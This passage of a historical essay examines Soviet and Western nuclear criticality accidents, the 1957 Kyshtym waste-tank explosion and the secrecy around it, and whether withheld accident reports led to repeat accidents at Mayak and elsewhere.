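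Valskii describes an April Fools' Day prank that suggests staff thought they could be fined for breaking safety rules. A physicist forged a notice that sent a colleague to the State Bank to pay such a fine. The colleague had committed a minor breach shortly before, and the joke depended on his believing that the plant would fine him for it.

McLaughlin and colleagues advise managers and regulators to encourage people to report their own process upsets, and to lean toward "learning more, not punishing more." They support this with a fatal accident they do not name. It matches the one at Mayak in December 1968, when the shift supervisor tried to bring a tank back within its limit. The other five fatal process accidents do not fit, because they began with a hidden deposit, an experiment, a stirrer, a mistaken bottle and an unauthorized shortcut.

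By then Mayak had alarms, so nobody could have concealed the chain reaction for two days, as happened in 1953. The alarms could not detect the excess in the tank before a chain reaction began, but the supervisor knew about it from the first sample. If he had expected help instead of blame, he could have reported it and waited for the results of further samples. The tank was not yet critical, and McLaughlin and colleagues mention no emergency that required him to act that night.

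## What did East and West know of each other's accidents, and when did the record open?

Western specialists had no account of any Mayak criticality accident until the 1990s. Soviet specialists could have read about most American accidents within a year or so, because the United States published reports on them, but nobody has documented whether they did. The Soviet government also hid a far larger accident at Mayak, the explosion of a waste tank in September 1957, and admitted it only in 1989. The CIA had heard of that explosion by May 1958 and also kept much of its information secret.

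### What the United States published

By the mid-1950s, American data on critical masses were appearing in magazines and journals. In October 1955 Hugh Paxton of Los Alamos described three of the laboratory's experimental assemblies in the trade magazine *Nucleonics*, and in 1956 a scientific journal published a paper on a bare sphere of enriched uranium. These assemblies were solid metal, so the figures were little use to a plant that handled solutions.

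Guidance for process plants came soon afterwards. According to McLaughlin and colleagues, some of the people who ran critical experiments saw the need for formal safety advice and began writing it with process experts on their own initiative. The result was the first *Nuclear Safety Guide*, the predecessor of Thomas's 1978 handbook. It came out as a classified report in 1956, and the Atomic Energy Commission reprinted it unclassified in 1957, so until then the collected guidance was secret in the United States too.

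Stratton, a member of the critical experiments group at Los Alamos, gathered the available accident descriptions in the first *Review of Criticality Accidents* in 1967. His colleague David Smith revised it in 1989, and the joint American and Russian review of 2000 is its second revision. For six of the seven American process accidents, Smith's revision cites a report dated the same year as the accident or the year after. *Nucleonics* had reported the Oak Ridge accident of June 1958 by that November, and the fatal Los Alamos accident of 30 December 1958 by April 1959.

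American reports did not always appear so quickly. Oak Ridge had accidents with experimental assemblies in May 1954 and February 1956, and the report that Smith cites for both is dated 1958. Outsiders also may not have been able to obtain a report in the year it was dated.

In his foreword to the 2000 review, Paxton wrote that Los Alamos had circulated accounts of its experimental accidents to discourage repeats, although nobody had been close enough to most of them to be hurt. The process accident of December 1958 did cause harm, and he wrote that publication had revealed obscure causes that specialists then had to take into account.

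### What Soviet specialists could have read

The United Nations held large conferences on the peaceful uses of atomic energy in Geneva in 1955 and 1958. In 1955 the Americans described small reactors that ran on uranium solution. In 1958 they presented experiments on power surges in such solutions, and Stratton and two colleagues analyzed fast power surges in simple systems. Another American paper was about an accident in Idaho in November 1955, in which a reactor core partially melted.

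Soviet scientists contributed to the 1955 conference, so Soviet institutes could obtain its proceedings. The scientists had also used earlier American releases, including the Smyth report, the official American account of the bomb project released in August 1945. Some people called it the Soviet Bible, according to Soran and Stillman (1982) in *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*.

None of this proves that the criticality data reached Mayak, where specialists were still relying on calculated critical volumes in 1957. They may not have seen the American figures, or they may have judged that the figures did not fit Mayak's vessels and concentrations. A handbook of safe limits would have helped a plant full of wide tanks, but the unclassified edition appeared in the same year as Mayak's second accident.

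American accident reports could not have helped with the first three Mayak accidents, because the first American process accident happened in June 1958, five months after the third Mayak accident, in which three experimenters lifted a tank.

### The only Soviet entry

The Soviet delegation to Geneva in 1955 did disclose two radiation injuries. In a medical paper, Guskova and Baisogolov described two people who had been close to a "reactor" and had received 300 and 450 roentgens of gamma and neutron radiation in a short time. They did not mention the place, date or cause.

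Stratton's review has an entry based on this paper under the heading "The U.S.S.R, 1953 or 1954", and Smith kept it in 1989. The entry suggests a small experimental assembly, possibly of metal, and a burst of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ fissions. For comparison, it gives the dose near Godiva, a uranium sphere at Los Alamos that had twice had accidents. The American reviewers had so little information that they relied on what they knew of accidents in the United States.

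The number of patients and the approximate date fit Mayak's accident of March 1953, but the doses do not, since the two operators in that accident received an estimated 1,000 and 100 rad. McLaughlin and colleagues removed the entry after going back to the medical paper and talking to Russian experts. They concluded that the radiation had come from some source other than a reactor accident, but they do not identify it, so the neutrons remain unexplained.

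Soviet specialists later published criticality data more freely than accounts of accidents. An American engineer could get Soviet data on critical solutions from their 1964 Geneva paper and the handbook excerpts translated in 1967 without learning that accidents with such solutions had killed four people at Mayak.

The gap distorted the Western picture of the danger. Smith's revision covered eight process accidents with two deaths, but by then there had been 20 worldwide, with seven deaths. Because all eight had involved solutions, he described this as the most obvious and significant feature of plant accidents. But in December 1978 an operator at the Siberian Chemical Combine had caused a chain reaction by putting solid plutonium ingots into a storage box meant for one ingot. According to Vargo, the operator received up to 250 rad to the whole body and up to 2,000 rad to the hands.

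### The waste-tank explosion of September 1957

Mayak stored its most radioactive liquid waste in steel tanks on a concrete base 8.2 meters underground. Each full tank held 70 to 80 tons. Radioactive decay heated the waste, and cooling water carried the heat away. *The causes and consequences of the nuclear disaster* (Ondrejcsik and Vass, 2025) describes how the cooling of tank 14 failed in September 1957. The water in the waste evaporated and left dry salts at 330 to 350°C.

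The salts were explosive because of the way Mayak separated plutonium. Its chemists dissolved spent fuel in nitric acid and then added acetic acid and a base, which left nitrates and acetates in the waste. Hot nitrate gives off oxygen, and acetate burns in it. On the afternoon of 29 September the mixture exploded and blew off a concrete lid weighing about 160 tons.

Published estimates of the force disagree widely. Ondrejcsik and Vass give 2.4 to 4.1 tons of TNT, while Naseer (2023), in *The 1957 Kyshtym disaster*, gives 70 to 100. The lower figure fits the chemistry better. Laboratory tests on one such mixture released 620 kilojoules per kilogram, so 30 tons of dry salt, the amount assumed in the lower estimate, would release

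30,000 kilograms × 620 kilojoules = 18.6 gigajoules,

or about 4.4 tons of TNT. Even 80 tons of dry salt would give only about 12.

The tank released about 740 petabecquerels of radioactivity (one petabecquerel is 10¹⁵ decays per second), close to the 770 that Ondrejcsik and Vass give for the 2011 Fukushima accident. About 90 percent fell within five kilometers, and the wind carried the rest northeast for 300 kilometers or more.

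The authorities moved about 600 people from the worst-affected villages within 7 to 10 days, and some 10,000 over the next year and a half, without telling them why. The evacuees had received an average of 12 rem before they left, and the most exposed group 52 rem. The authorities then closed 700 square kilometers to farming and settlement, but people went on using part of it. Naseer attributes this to a shortage of clean pasture and a lack of official information about the contamination. Secrecy about this accident therefore probably added to the doses people received.

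### What Western intelligence knew and withheld

Rumors reached the West quickly. A Copenhagen newspaper reported a catastrophic Soviet nuclear accident in April 1958 but linked it to weapons tests. The CIA first heard of an accident that May, according to the November 1977 press report *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*. The Black Vault, an online archive of released government documents, traces the information to the Brussels world's fair. In 1962 a Western list of nuclear incidents included an unconfirmed report of a major reactor accident.

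The public debate began in 1976, when Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet geneticist living in England, wrote that buried nuclear waste had exploded near the town of Kyshtym. He supported the claim with studies that Soviet ecologists had published in open journals. The studies described plants and animals on contaminated land without saying where the land was or how it had been contaminated, and Medvedev worked out the region from the species named. Oak Ridge researchers went through more than 150 such articles and in 1979 agreed that a large contaminated area existed.

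The CIA released 14 documents on the subject in 1977 and withheld 15 others, mainly for national security reasons. A year later, its advisory panel on nuclear intelligence suggested publishing an unclassified account to correct exaggerated press stories. *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), a secret memorandum to the CIA's director, advised against it because the agency risked being caught up in the intense US debate about nuclear power and waste storage.

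Rabl (2012) goes further in *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957*, writing that informants and aerial photographs had given the CIA a clear picture by 1960, and that the documents stayed secret to protect the nuclear industry's image and avoid questions about Hanford. The memorandum supports part of this, because it shows that domestic politics influenced the decision. But it casts doubt on the claim that the CIA had a clear picture, because it refers to a reactor accident and calls a massive explosion in a waste store "a scientifically incredible event." Either the agency had never established the cause, or the office responsible for the memorandum did not know what other parts of the agency knew. If the CIA had published its account in 1978, the account would probably have misled the public.

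Other parts of the American government were less certain. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), answering a commissioner's May 1978 request, discussed a waste explosion as a possibility. Soran and Stillman rejected it in a 1982 report that the Department of Energy had requested, and blamed the contamination on leaking reactor fuel, fumes from the chemical plant and waste left in open ponds. They were right that Mayak had badly polluted the Techa River, which ran past the plant. They also considered that a dried-out pond might have exploded if it contained ammonium nitrate and a flammable solvent, which is close to what happened in the tank.

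Their analysis went wrong partly because they assumed Mayak had copied Hanford. Western plants never used the acetate process, so the comparison gave them no reason to think of the salt that served as fuel. *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019), a blog essay, concludes from later Soviet records that Medvedev was much closer to the truth than either the Los Alamos report or an earlier critique by "Stratton and his colleagues", probably the Stratton who had compiled the accident review.

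In June 1989 the Soviet Union acknowledged the explosion for the first time, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*.

The waste explosion was unusually hard to hide. It released more than a thousand times as much energy as the criticality accident of 1953, emptied villages and left contamination that ecologists studied for decades. Yet outsiders argued about its cause for 13 years after Medvedev's first article. The criticality accidents left no such evidence, because almost all the radioactive material stayed inside the building. No satellite or journal search could have revealed them, so outsiders could learn of them only if people inside the Soviet complex chose to talk or release documents.

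### How the record opened

Scientists from Los Alamos and Russia began to exchange information in the early 1990s and soon discussed criticality safety. The joint review took nearly eight years from first idea to publication, so the idea dates from about 1992. By 1994 Los Alamos was in contact with IPPE, the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow and the two Russian weapons laboratories, at Sarov (formerly Arzamas-16) and Snezhinsk (formerly Chelyabinsk-70).

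The weapons laboratory at Snezhinsk described a fatal accident of its own at a conference in Albuquerque in September 1995. In *RFNC-VNIITF Physical Experimental Division and a Short Historical Sketch of Critical Mass Measurements*, Voloshin, Pogrebov and Teryokhin (1995) reported that two experienced researchers were assembling a uranium experiment by hand on 5 April 1968. The researchers had left the lower half of the outer shell too high after the previous experiment and had not switched on the alarm. The assembly became critical as they guided the upper half into place with a crane, and both men died. Voloshin and colleagues blamed overconfidence and haste, and promised more technical detail.

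Much of the Mayak record came out through an American training course. In late 1996, the Department of Energy planned a criticality course for Russian nuclear regulators, to be held in August 1997. Russia then had two new accidents, at Novosibirsk in May 1997 and at Sarov in June. The American organizers asked their hosts for some history, and Vladimir Frolov of IPPE gave a talk. Vargo based his 1999 report on notes from the talk and the discussion that followed, which moved too fast for him to attribute every detail.

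The hosts were still reluctant to discuss the accident that had happened at Sarov two months earlier, and Vargo had to piece it together from news reports. By May 2000, McLaughlin and colleagues could publish an account of it with drawings of the building and the experiment, and a calculated power history.

Frolov was one of three Russians who co-wrote the 2000 review. The team worked from the original notes and also questioned specialists in Russia, who took calls at home late at night so that the Americans could meet in mid-morning. Gennadiy Starodubtsev of Mayak, who was at Los Alamos on other business, answered questions one evening after a full day's work and came back two evenings later for another four hours. He accepted only a meal in return each time. The American authors write that he wanted the account of the seven Mayak accidents to be accurate and complete.

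The new edition dropped the mistaken Soviet entry and added 19 Russian accidents and the one at Tokaimura, so the total rose from 41 to 60. Much of the detail depended on a few people being willing to spend their evenings on it.

Vargo had warned that his list was probably incomplete. Stratton had counted 29 American criticality accidents between 1946 and 1966, 21 of them in research on critical systems, but Vargo had heard of only one such research accident in Russia. The 2000 review lists six, so his list was indeed incomplete. One of the five he had missed was the accident at Snezhinsk, which the laboratory there had publicly described in Albuquerque four years before his report.

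### The accounts of 1999 and 2000

Frolov contributed to both accounts, so they probably differ less because of conflicting witnesses than because one is based on notes of a talk and the other on work with documents.

| Detail | Vargo, 1999 | McLaughlin and colleagues, 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium in the vessel, Mayak 1953 | 650 g | 848 g |
| Operator beside the vessel, 1953 | Should have died within a week | Died 35 years later |
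| Dose of the operator who died, Mayak 1957 | 750 to 1,000 rad | About 3,000 rad |
| Mass limit, Mayak 1965 | 2 kg | 0.3 kg |
| First accident at the Siberian Chemical Combine | 14 August 1961 | 14 July 1961 |
| Its third accident | 13 December 1963 | 2 December 1963 |
| Accident at Electrostal | 13 November 1965 | 3 November 1965 |

Some of these errors look like slips of hearing or note-taking, such as "13" for "3". The errors about the victims came from Vargo's attempts to infer missing facts. He had no medical outcome for the 1953 operator, so he concluded from the reported dose of 1,000 rad that the man should have died within a week. For 1957 he had the date of death but no dose, so he estimated the dose from the survival time. He made clear that these were inferences, and both were reasonable but badly wrong.

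The mistaken masses would have changed the lessons readers drew. In the 1999 account, the vessel in the 1953 accident held 650 grams, 175 grams below the critical mass that the Soviet investigators had worked out. A reader could not tell from this why a chain reaction had started. The figure is close to the 624 grams implied by the false log, so it may have come from that log.

The limit Vargo gives for 1965 makes the overload look like only 10 percent, so an engineer who read his account would conclude that the limit left too little margin and should be lower. The actual overload was too large for any reasonable margin to cover. Vargo mentions poor records and personnel errors but omits the laboratory's mistaken telephone call, the detail another plant could most easily have acted on.

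Documents could correct these errors in 2000, but by then some witnesses had died. The operator from the 1953 accident died in about 1988, a few years before the first contacts with Los Alamos. The only survivor of the team that lifted the tank in 1958 died in 1982. She might have been able to say how the men had moved it; the Sandia researchers had to make an assumption. The operator injured in 1968 was still alive in 1999, but no published account mentions an interview with him.

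Some gaps in the record have causes other than the delay. The 1953 investigators began within days but never traced the unrecorded transfer. Outsiders also still depend on the 2000 review. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* states that its descriptions are effectively all that is available on the Russian accidents, and readers cannot compare them with the original notes.

According to the 2000 review, the three men who held the tank in 1958 died within five to six days, but the medical histories published in 2023 show that one of them lived until the tenth day.

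## Did secrecy cause the accidents to repeat?

Secrecy may well have contributed to Mayak's repeat accident of December 1965, and could have played a part in the one of December 1968. But it does not explain the series as a whole. The United States published reports on the six process accidents at its plants between June 1958 and July 1964, yet some of those also repeated earlier ones.

Secrecy can be blamed for a repeat accident only if the accident would probably not have happened had information been shared more freely. For that to be true, an earlier accident must have held a relevant lesson that secrecy kept from the people who needed it. The lesson must also have been specific enough for them to recognize their own mistake, and they must have been likely to act on it despite the cost and the pressure to produce. Mayak's 1953 accident was the first process accident anywhere, so it could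 not have been a repeat caused by secrecy.

### The national records

| | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Process accidents, 1945–1957 | 2 | 0 |
| Process accidents, 1958–1965 | 8 | 6 |
| Process accidents, 1966–1999 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 7 |
| Deaths within weeks of the accident | 5 | 2 |

The United States, the more open country, had fewer accidents in total than the Soviet Union, but the timing was similar. Each had about one accident a year around 1960, and McLaughlin and colleagues put the later frequency at about one every ten years. The American decline began after July 1964 and the Russian one after December 1965. If publication had been the main protection, American plants should have avoided the peak or come out of it much sooner.

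The number of accidents is also small. If the two countries had faced the same risk, chance alone would split 20 accidents at least as unevenly as 13 to 7 about one time in four.

A fair comparison requires accident rates, but McLaughlin and colleagues do not report how much material either country processed. If Soviet plants handled 1.9 times as many batches as American ones, the two rates were equal. Production totals in tons would not be enough for the comparison, because the risk depended on how many batches went through wide vessels.

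The death tolls are also weak evidence about the effect of secrecy. Three of the five Russian deaths came from a single accident, in which three men lifted a tank. Three of the seven American accidents happened at the Idaho Chemical Processing Plant, where thick shielding protected the staff from direct radiation. The other four American accidents killed two people, so an unshielded accident was about as deadly in the United States as in Russia.

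However, similar records do not prove that secrecy was harmless. The United States kept its first collected safety guidance secret until 1957, and Soviet plants may have benefited from American openness because Soviet specialists could read American accident reports. Both would narrow the gap between the two countries' records. Published reports were also incomplete. *Systematics of Reconstructed Process Facility Criticality Accidents*, a 1999 conference paper, concluded that the descriptions of 21 process accidents, including the American and British ones, contained too little information for detailed modeling.

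Openness did not prevent repeats even within a single plant. In October 1959 an operator at a plant in Idaho was using compressed air to mix uranium solution in a bank of narrow storage pipes. A pressure gauge was broken, so he opened the valve until he could tell from other signs that air was flowing. The air pushed the solution over a raised loop of pipe meant to stop it, and about 200 liters siphoned into a large waste tank and became critical. The plant had another criticality accident in January 1961, probably because a bubble of compressed air forced about 40 liters of uranium solution out of a narrow pipe into a wide section above it.

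The US Atomic Energy Commission's *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* (1971) gives almost the same cause for both accidents: solution had "surged" or somebody had "pumped" it from safe to unsafe geometry. Investigators also found in both cases that operators did not know the equipment well. The plant's own staff had every opportunity to learn from the first accident, yet air moved solution into unsafe geometry again only 15 months later.

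### Tracing particular lessons

National totals cannot show whether a particular report would have prevented a particular accident. Several pairs of accidents allow a closer test.

| Lesson | Earlier accident | Later accident | Interval | Published in between? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent can collect fissile material | Los Alamos, December 1958 | Tomsk-7, December 1963 | Almost 5 years | Yes |
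| Solvent can collect fissile material | Tomsk-7, December 1963 | Mayak, December 1968 | 5 years | No |
| Solvent can collect fissile material | Los Alamos, December 1958 | Windscale, August 1970 | Almost 12 years | Yes |
| Results given by telephone can be wrong | Tomsk-7, January 1963 | Mayak, December 1965 | Almost 3 years | No |
| Switching off a stirrer can restart the reaction | Mayak, September 1962 | Wood River Junction, July 1964 | Almost 2 years | No |
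| Going back in can expose more people | Wood River Junction, July 1964 | Mayak, December 1968 | Over 4 years | Yes |

### Solvent: Los Alamos, Tomsk-7, Mayak and Windscale

The Los Alamos accident of 30 December 1958 happened during an annual inventory. The plant recovered plutonium from slag, crucibles and other low-plutonium residues, and its solutions normally contained less than 0.1 grams of plutonium per liter. The staff had interrupted the normal flow to find out how much plutonium each vessel held. They washed plutonium-rich solids, which they should have handled separately, out of two vessels and into a third.

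About 200 liters of this mixture, including nitric acid, then went into a tank one meter across that already held 295 liters of emulsified water and solvent. McLaughlin and colleagues believe the acid separated the emulsion. The solvent rose to the top with nearly all the plutonium, 3.1 kilograms in 160 liters, while the 330 liters of water below held 60 grams.

The floating layer was 20.3 centimeters thick and would have become critical at 21. The stirrer pushed liquid up the wall of the tank and thickened the middle of the layer by the missing seven millimeters in about a second. Within about three seconds the stirrer had mixed the layers and diluted the plutonium enough to end the reaction permanently. The operator, looking into the tank through a sight glass, received roughly 12,000 rem to his upper body.

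The explanation was soon public. The laboratory distributed *Nuclear-Critical Accident at the Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory on December 30, 1958* (Paxton, Baker and colleagues, 1959) 52 days after the accident, and the Department of Commerce sold it for 50 cents. In April 1959, the magazine *Nucleonics* printed the official findings, including the plutonium-rich solvent and the effect of the stirrer, as *Los Alamos December 30, 1958 Criticality Accident*.

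Almost five years later, solvent caused an accident at the Siberian Chemical Combine in Tomsk-7. The plant purified enriched uranium and moved solutions by vacuum. Stray liquid in the vacuum lines collected in two traps backed by a reserve vessel, all 50 centimeters across. The designers expected only water-based solution there, so they fitted level gauges that needed a conducting liquid. Solvent built up in the reserve vessel without setting off the gauge because it does not conduct well enough. Each time new solution arrived, the solvent extracted some of its uranium. Nobody had emptied the vessel for eight days when the criticality alarm sounded on the night of 2 December 1963.

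The emergency team did not know about the solvent either. The vessel held 65 liters of it, containing 2.1 kilograms of uranium. After 15 excursions, the team poured in 30 liters of cadmium solution, expecting it to mix with the contents and absorb neutrons. The cadmium solution was water-based, so it sank beneath the solvent and lifted it out of the vessel's rounded bottom, which happened to stop the reaction. When the team began to siphon liquid from the bottom, the solvent sank back into its more compact shape and caused a sixteenth excursion. Nobody received a dose as high as 5 rem.

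The Los Alamos report was thus available in time, if anyone at Tomsk-7 could get a copy. A reader would have learned from it that solvent can draw fissile material out of weak solution and hold it in a layer. The engineers at Tomsk-7 probably knew that already, since they used solvent to extract uranium. They had not realized that solvent was reaching the vacuum system, and they would not have learned this from a report about an emulsion in an American tank. A careful reader might have gone on to ask where else solvent could collect, but that would have taken more imagination than copying a remedy.

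The Tomsk-7 accident offered a much more relevant lesson for Mayak, where instruments also failed to detect solvent in tanks meant for water-based solution. Solvent could reach Mayak's tanks by three routes, one of which was the vacuum and vent lines, much as at Tomsk-7. A Mayak engineer who had read an account of the Tomsk-7 accident would have had good reason to check those lines or occasionally look inside the tanks.

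It is unknown whether anyone at Mayak had such an account. Even if a check had found the solvent earlier, the supervisor would still have had to decide what to do with it. On the night of the accident, he found it in the samples and had his staff transfer it to a forbidden vessel. Earlier discovery would have helped mainly by giving the plant time to plan the removal. Secrecy is therefore a possible cause of the accident, but the accident also depended on the supervisor's decision.

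The Windscale accident, on 24 August 1970, is the best evidence that publication was not enough to prevent repeat accidents. British engineers could read the American reports in their own language, and they also had Stratton's 1967 review, which described 34 accidents and their causes. The plant recovered plutonium from scrap. Staff dissolved the scrap, adjusted the solution to 6 or 7 grams of plutonium per liter and lifted it by vacuum into a transfer vessel. From there it drained through a U-shaped trap 7.6 meters deep, which kept contamination from flowing back.

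Some 39 liters of solvent had entered the transfer vessel, and the trap kept it there. The water-based solution weighed 1.3 kilograms per liter and the solvent 0.96. The 7.6 meters of solution in one arm of the trap could therefore hold up a column of solvent

7.6 meters × 1.3 ÷ 0.96 = 10.3 meters

tall in the other. The solvent could not drain, and every batch that passed through it left some plutonium behind. In the end it held about 2.15 kilograms. Its chemical condition suggested that it had been there for months and perhaps for two years.

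The layers were subcritical while solution was pouring in and again once they had separated. For a few seconds after the pouring stopped, a band of mixed liquid between them made the arrangement reactive enough to go critical. The excursion was small, and the two people in the plant received 2 rad or less.

The trap at Windscale was considered a safety feature. In the published American case, a stirrer had set off the reaction, so the case gave no particular reason to ask how a trap would affect a lighter liquid. An open report did not prevent the accident in Britain, so it is hard to be confident that one would have prevented an accident in Siberia.

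### Results by telephone: Tomsk-7 and Mayak

At Tomsk-7 in January 1963, a supervisor misread a laboratory result by a factor of ten, and a later result given by telephone for the wrong vessel seemed to confirm his figure. The plant allowed operators to reuse weak solution to dissolve the next batch, as long as the dissolver held no more than 400 grams of uranium. Relying on the wrong figure, the next supervisor had operators pour solution containing about 1,260 grams onto a fresh batch containing another 1,255. They then filtered the resulting solution into a vessel 39 centimeters across, where it went critical nine times in about ten hours and produced 7.9 × 10¹⁷ fissions, more than any accident at Mayak. Four people standing ten meters away received 6 to 17 rad.

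A written result would have prevented the mistake at Mayak in December 1965. The laboratory had the right figure, and the operator who telephoned for it would presumably have used it if he had received it in writing. No other repeat accident at Mayak had an earlier lesson that was as easy to apply and matched it as closely.

Much would have depended on how the report described the accident. Vargo attributes the 1963 accident to the laboratory's use of two units, which meant that a batch of 5 percent uranium could be recorded as 5 grams per kilogram instead of 50. He mentions a second faulty analysis but no telephone call. A manager at Mayak who read that version would have standardized the units, which would not have prevented the 1965 accident because the error that year involved the batch rather than the units.

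Tomsk-7 itself had not fully absorbed the lesson by December 1978, although it had known about its own earlier accident for 15 years. That month, an operator there was in a hurry to move plutonium ingots between workstations. He asked a colleague to help, which the rules forbade, and gave the instructions orally. The colleague put an ingot into a container that already held one. The first operator came back, assumed without checking that his colleague had done as he asked, and added two more. The container, meant for one ingot, now held four, with a total mass of 10.7 kilograms, enough to start a chain reaction. McLaughlin and colleagues conclude from both the telephone errors and the misunderstood instructions that important information should always be in writing.

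These doubts weaken the case for 1965 but do not remove it. Mayak could have avoided that accident by having one office stop giving one kind of information by telephone, without changing its whole culture.

### Going back in: Wood River Junction and Mayak

A private company opened a plant at Wood River Junction, Rhode Island, in March 1964 to recover highly enriched uranium from scrap. Its operators cleaned a solvent, trichloroethane, by shaking it with sodium carbonate solution in bottles 12.7 centimeters across. The work was tedious, and on 16 July a supervisor let an operator use a mixing tank 45.7 centimeters across instead. The tank was safe as long as the solvent held no more than the permitted 0.08 percent uranium.

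The following week, workers cleared a blocked pipe and stored the resulting solution, which contained 256 grams of uranium per liter, in bottles of the same type. They labeled the bottles correctly. On the evening of 24 July an operator mistook one for solvent and poured it into the tank, where a stirrer was running. The solution became critical after he had poured in nearly all of the 2.8 kilograms of uranium. He received about 10,000 rad and died 49 hours later. Investigators found the label on the floor near his cart.

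An hour and a half after the accident, the plant superintendent and the shift supervisor went in to drain the tank. The superintendent switched off the stirrer and left the room. The stirrer had been holding the liquid in a vortex, and when the vortex collapsed, the reaction started again. The alarm was still sounding from the first excursion, so neither man noticed the second. They learned of it only when their estimated doses, about 60 and 100 rad, were far too high for what they had described.

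Mayak's staff had learned in September 1962 that a dissolver could go critical again after they switched off its stirrer. The physical cause was somewhat different, since at Mayak solid material probably settled to the bottom. A published account would still have warned against what the superintendent did. Soviet secrecy thus kept a useful lesson from Americans as well as Soviet workers.

The men in Rhode Island probably would not have read a Soviet report on the Mayak accidents, even if one had been published. A good American example of how to respond to a criticality accident was already in print. After the Hanford accident of April 1962, staff used a remote-controlled robot with a television camera to explore the building, find the vessel, read the meters and work the valves. The journal *Nuclear Safety* published an article on the accident in 1963. The small Rhode Island company had no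 such robot, but it could have copied the principle of finding out what was in the vessel, and what might disturb it, before sending anyone in.

The lesson from Wood River Junction would have been even less useful at Mayak in December 1968. American investigators had reported on the accident by November 1964, so it was not secret. A story about two Americans might have made the danger more vivid to the shift supervisor who went back in, but he ignored a direct order and a rising radiation meter, so his mistake was not due to a lack of information.

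### Plants that already had the information

Some later accidents happened at plants that had already identified the hazard. A 1974 safety analysis at the Idaho plant identified the risk that a chemical feed might become too dilute and let uranium build up in a column. It wrongly assumed that the feed would also have to stop before the buildup became dangerous. In 1978 a leaking valve diluted the feed for about a month. The chart recorder on the tank had run out of paper weeks earlier, the density alarm did not work, and the operators were using an old procedure that left out the sampling step. The column held about 10 kilograms of uranium, ten times the usual amount, when it became critical that October.

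At the Novosibirsk fuel plant, workers opened a vessel in 1996 and found a solid deposit of 5.5 kilograms, mostly uranium, that had been forming for more than ten years. They removed it but did not look for similar deposits farther along the line, mainly because the safety limits there did not require monitoring. In May 1997 such a deposit caused an accident in two tanks downstream. As in the accident that killed an operator at Mayak 40 years earlier, uranium had slowly built up in a vessel nobody checked. The deposit found in 1996 was a clearer warning of this danger than any report from Mayak could have been.

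Reports of earlier criticality accidents had already been published when the Tokaimura accident happened in 1999. The company had told regulators that such an accident was not credible, and they had accepted this. The workers poured seven batches of uranium solution into a tank 45 centimeters across, instead of the narrow columns specified in the license, because the tank made it easier to fill the product containers. The solution became critical, and two of the workers died. According to McLaughlin and colleagues, people at every level of the company had a weak understanding of what makes a solution critical.

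### Production, vessels and broken rules

The Soviet Union and the United States had their worst years at the same time, which pressure to produce explains better than secrecy, since secrecy differed between the two countries. McLaughlin and colleagues point out that most of the accidents happened at the height of the Cold War, when output of fissile material was growing quickly and attention to criticality safety had not kept up. The Hanford facility that had the 1962 accident, for example, had started as a pilot plant and only later went into production.

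Poor records and broken rules were the immediate cause of most of Mayak's accidents, and many of these failures happened among people who were allowed to know the facts. For example, the engineer who falsified the log in 1960 deceived his own colleagues.

The strongest alternative to secrecy as an explanation is the cost of replacing wide vessels. This was a problem even at Los Alamos, which had the best knowledge available. About a month before the fatal accident, its criticality safety committee had reviewed the whole plutonium process area. The laboratory was already planning to replace the large tanks with pipes six inches (15.2 centimeters) across, just inside the limit Thomas later gave, but expected to need six to eight months to obtain and install them. In the meantime it relied on procedures, which had worked for more than seven years.

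After the operator died, the laboratory rushed the order and installed the new equipment before it restarted the plant about six weeks later. It must have done some of the preparation already, so the two periods are not strictly comparable, but it could evidently have replaced the old tanks sooner. It knew the remedy and had decided to apply it, but it kept using the tanks because the danger did not seem urgent. Hanford had also approved a new plant before its 1962 accident.

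Mayak also knew the remedy after 1960, when it replaced one wide vessel with a narrow one, so a fuller account of foreign accidents would have added little. A narrow dissolver would have prevented the 1965 accident regardless of what the laboratory said by telephone.

McLaughlin and colleagues found that every one of the 22 accidents had several causes. Secrecy could have been one of them, since removing a single cause can be enough to prevent an accident. In 1965, either a written result or a narrow vessel would have prevented the accident. The written result would have cost less, but the narrow vessel would also have protected against later mistakes, including those that didn't involve a telephone.

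Secrecy could also have contributed indirectly, by sparing Soviet managers public pressure that might have made them replace the vessels sooner. How long plants stayed closed after accidents is a rough check on this. Tomsk-7 was running again within 12 hours of its January 1963 accident, and Mayak usually restarted within days. But Oak Ridge restarted within three days in 1958, and the Idaho plant let workers return about five hours after its 1961 excursion. Novosibirsk stayed closed for about three months in 1997, when outsiders were watching and the Cold War demand for material had ended.

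## Can an industry that keeps secrets still learn from its accidents?

A closed industry can learn from its accidents if somebody makes sure its members act on what they hear. Nuclear power is a better test of this than Mayak because many plants ran nearly identical reactors, so a lesson from one applied directly to the others. At Mayak, secrecy could explain at most two of the repeat accidents. Soviet designers knew about the fault that made the 1986 Chernobyl accident so severe years before it happened. Before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an engineer at an American manufacturer had written down the advice the operators needed, and no secrecy law stopped the company from sending it to them.

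### Leningrad and Chernobyl

The first RBMK started up at the Leningrad plant in 1973. The RBMK is a large Soviet reactor in which graphite slows the neutrons and boiling water carries away the heat. Steam absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so with partly used fuel, more boiling speeds up the reaction, which causes still more boiling. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by the IAEA's advisory group INSAG, reports that losing all the water could raise k by four to five times the amount needed to make a steadily running reactor prompt critical.

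*The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024) reconstructs the plant's accident of 30 November 1975, mostly from memoirs. An operator who meant to disconnect an idle turbine generator disconnected the working one, and the reactor shut down automatically. Xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, then built up in the fuel. To restore output and protect its bonus, the shift restarted the reactor against the rules, pulling out nearly all the control rods, which also absorb neutrons. Most of the core stayed inactive while the power in one small region rose steeply. A fuel channel burst, and the plant had to remove nearly 100 fuel assemblies. Estimates of the radioactivity released range from about 5 to 55 petabecquerels, at most a thirteenth of the release from Mayak's waste tank in 1957.

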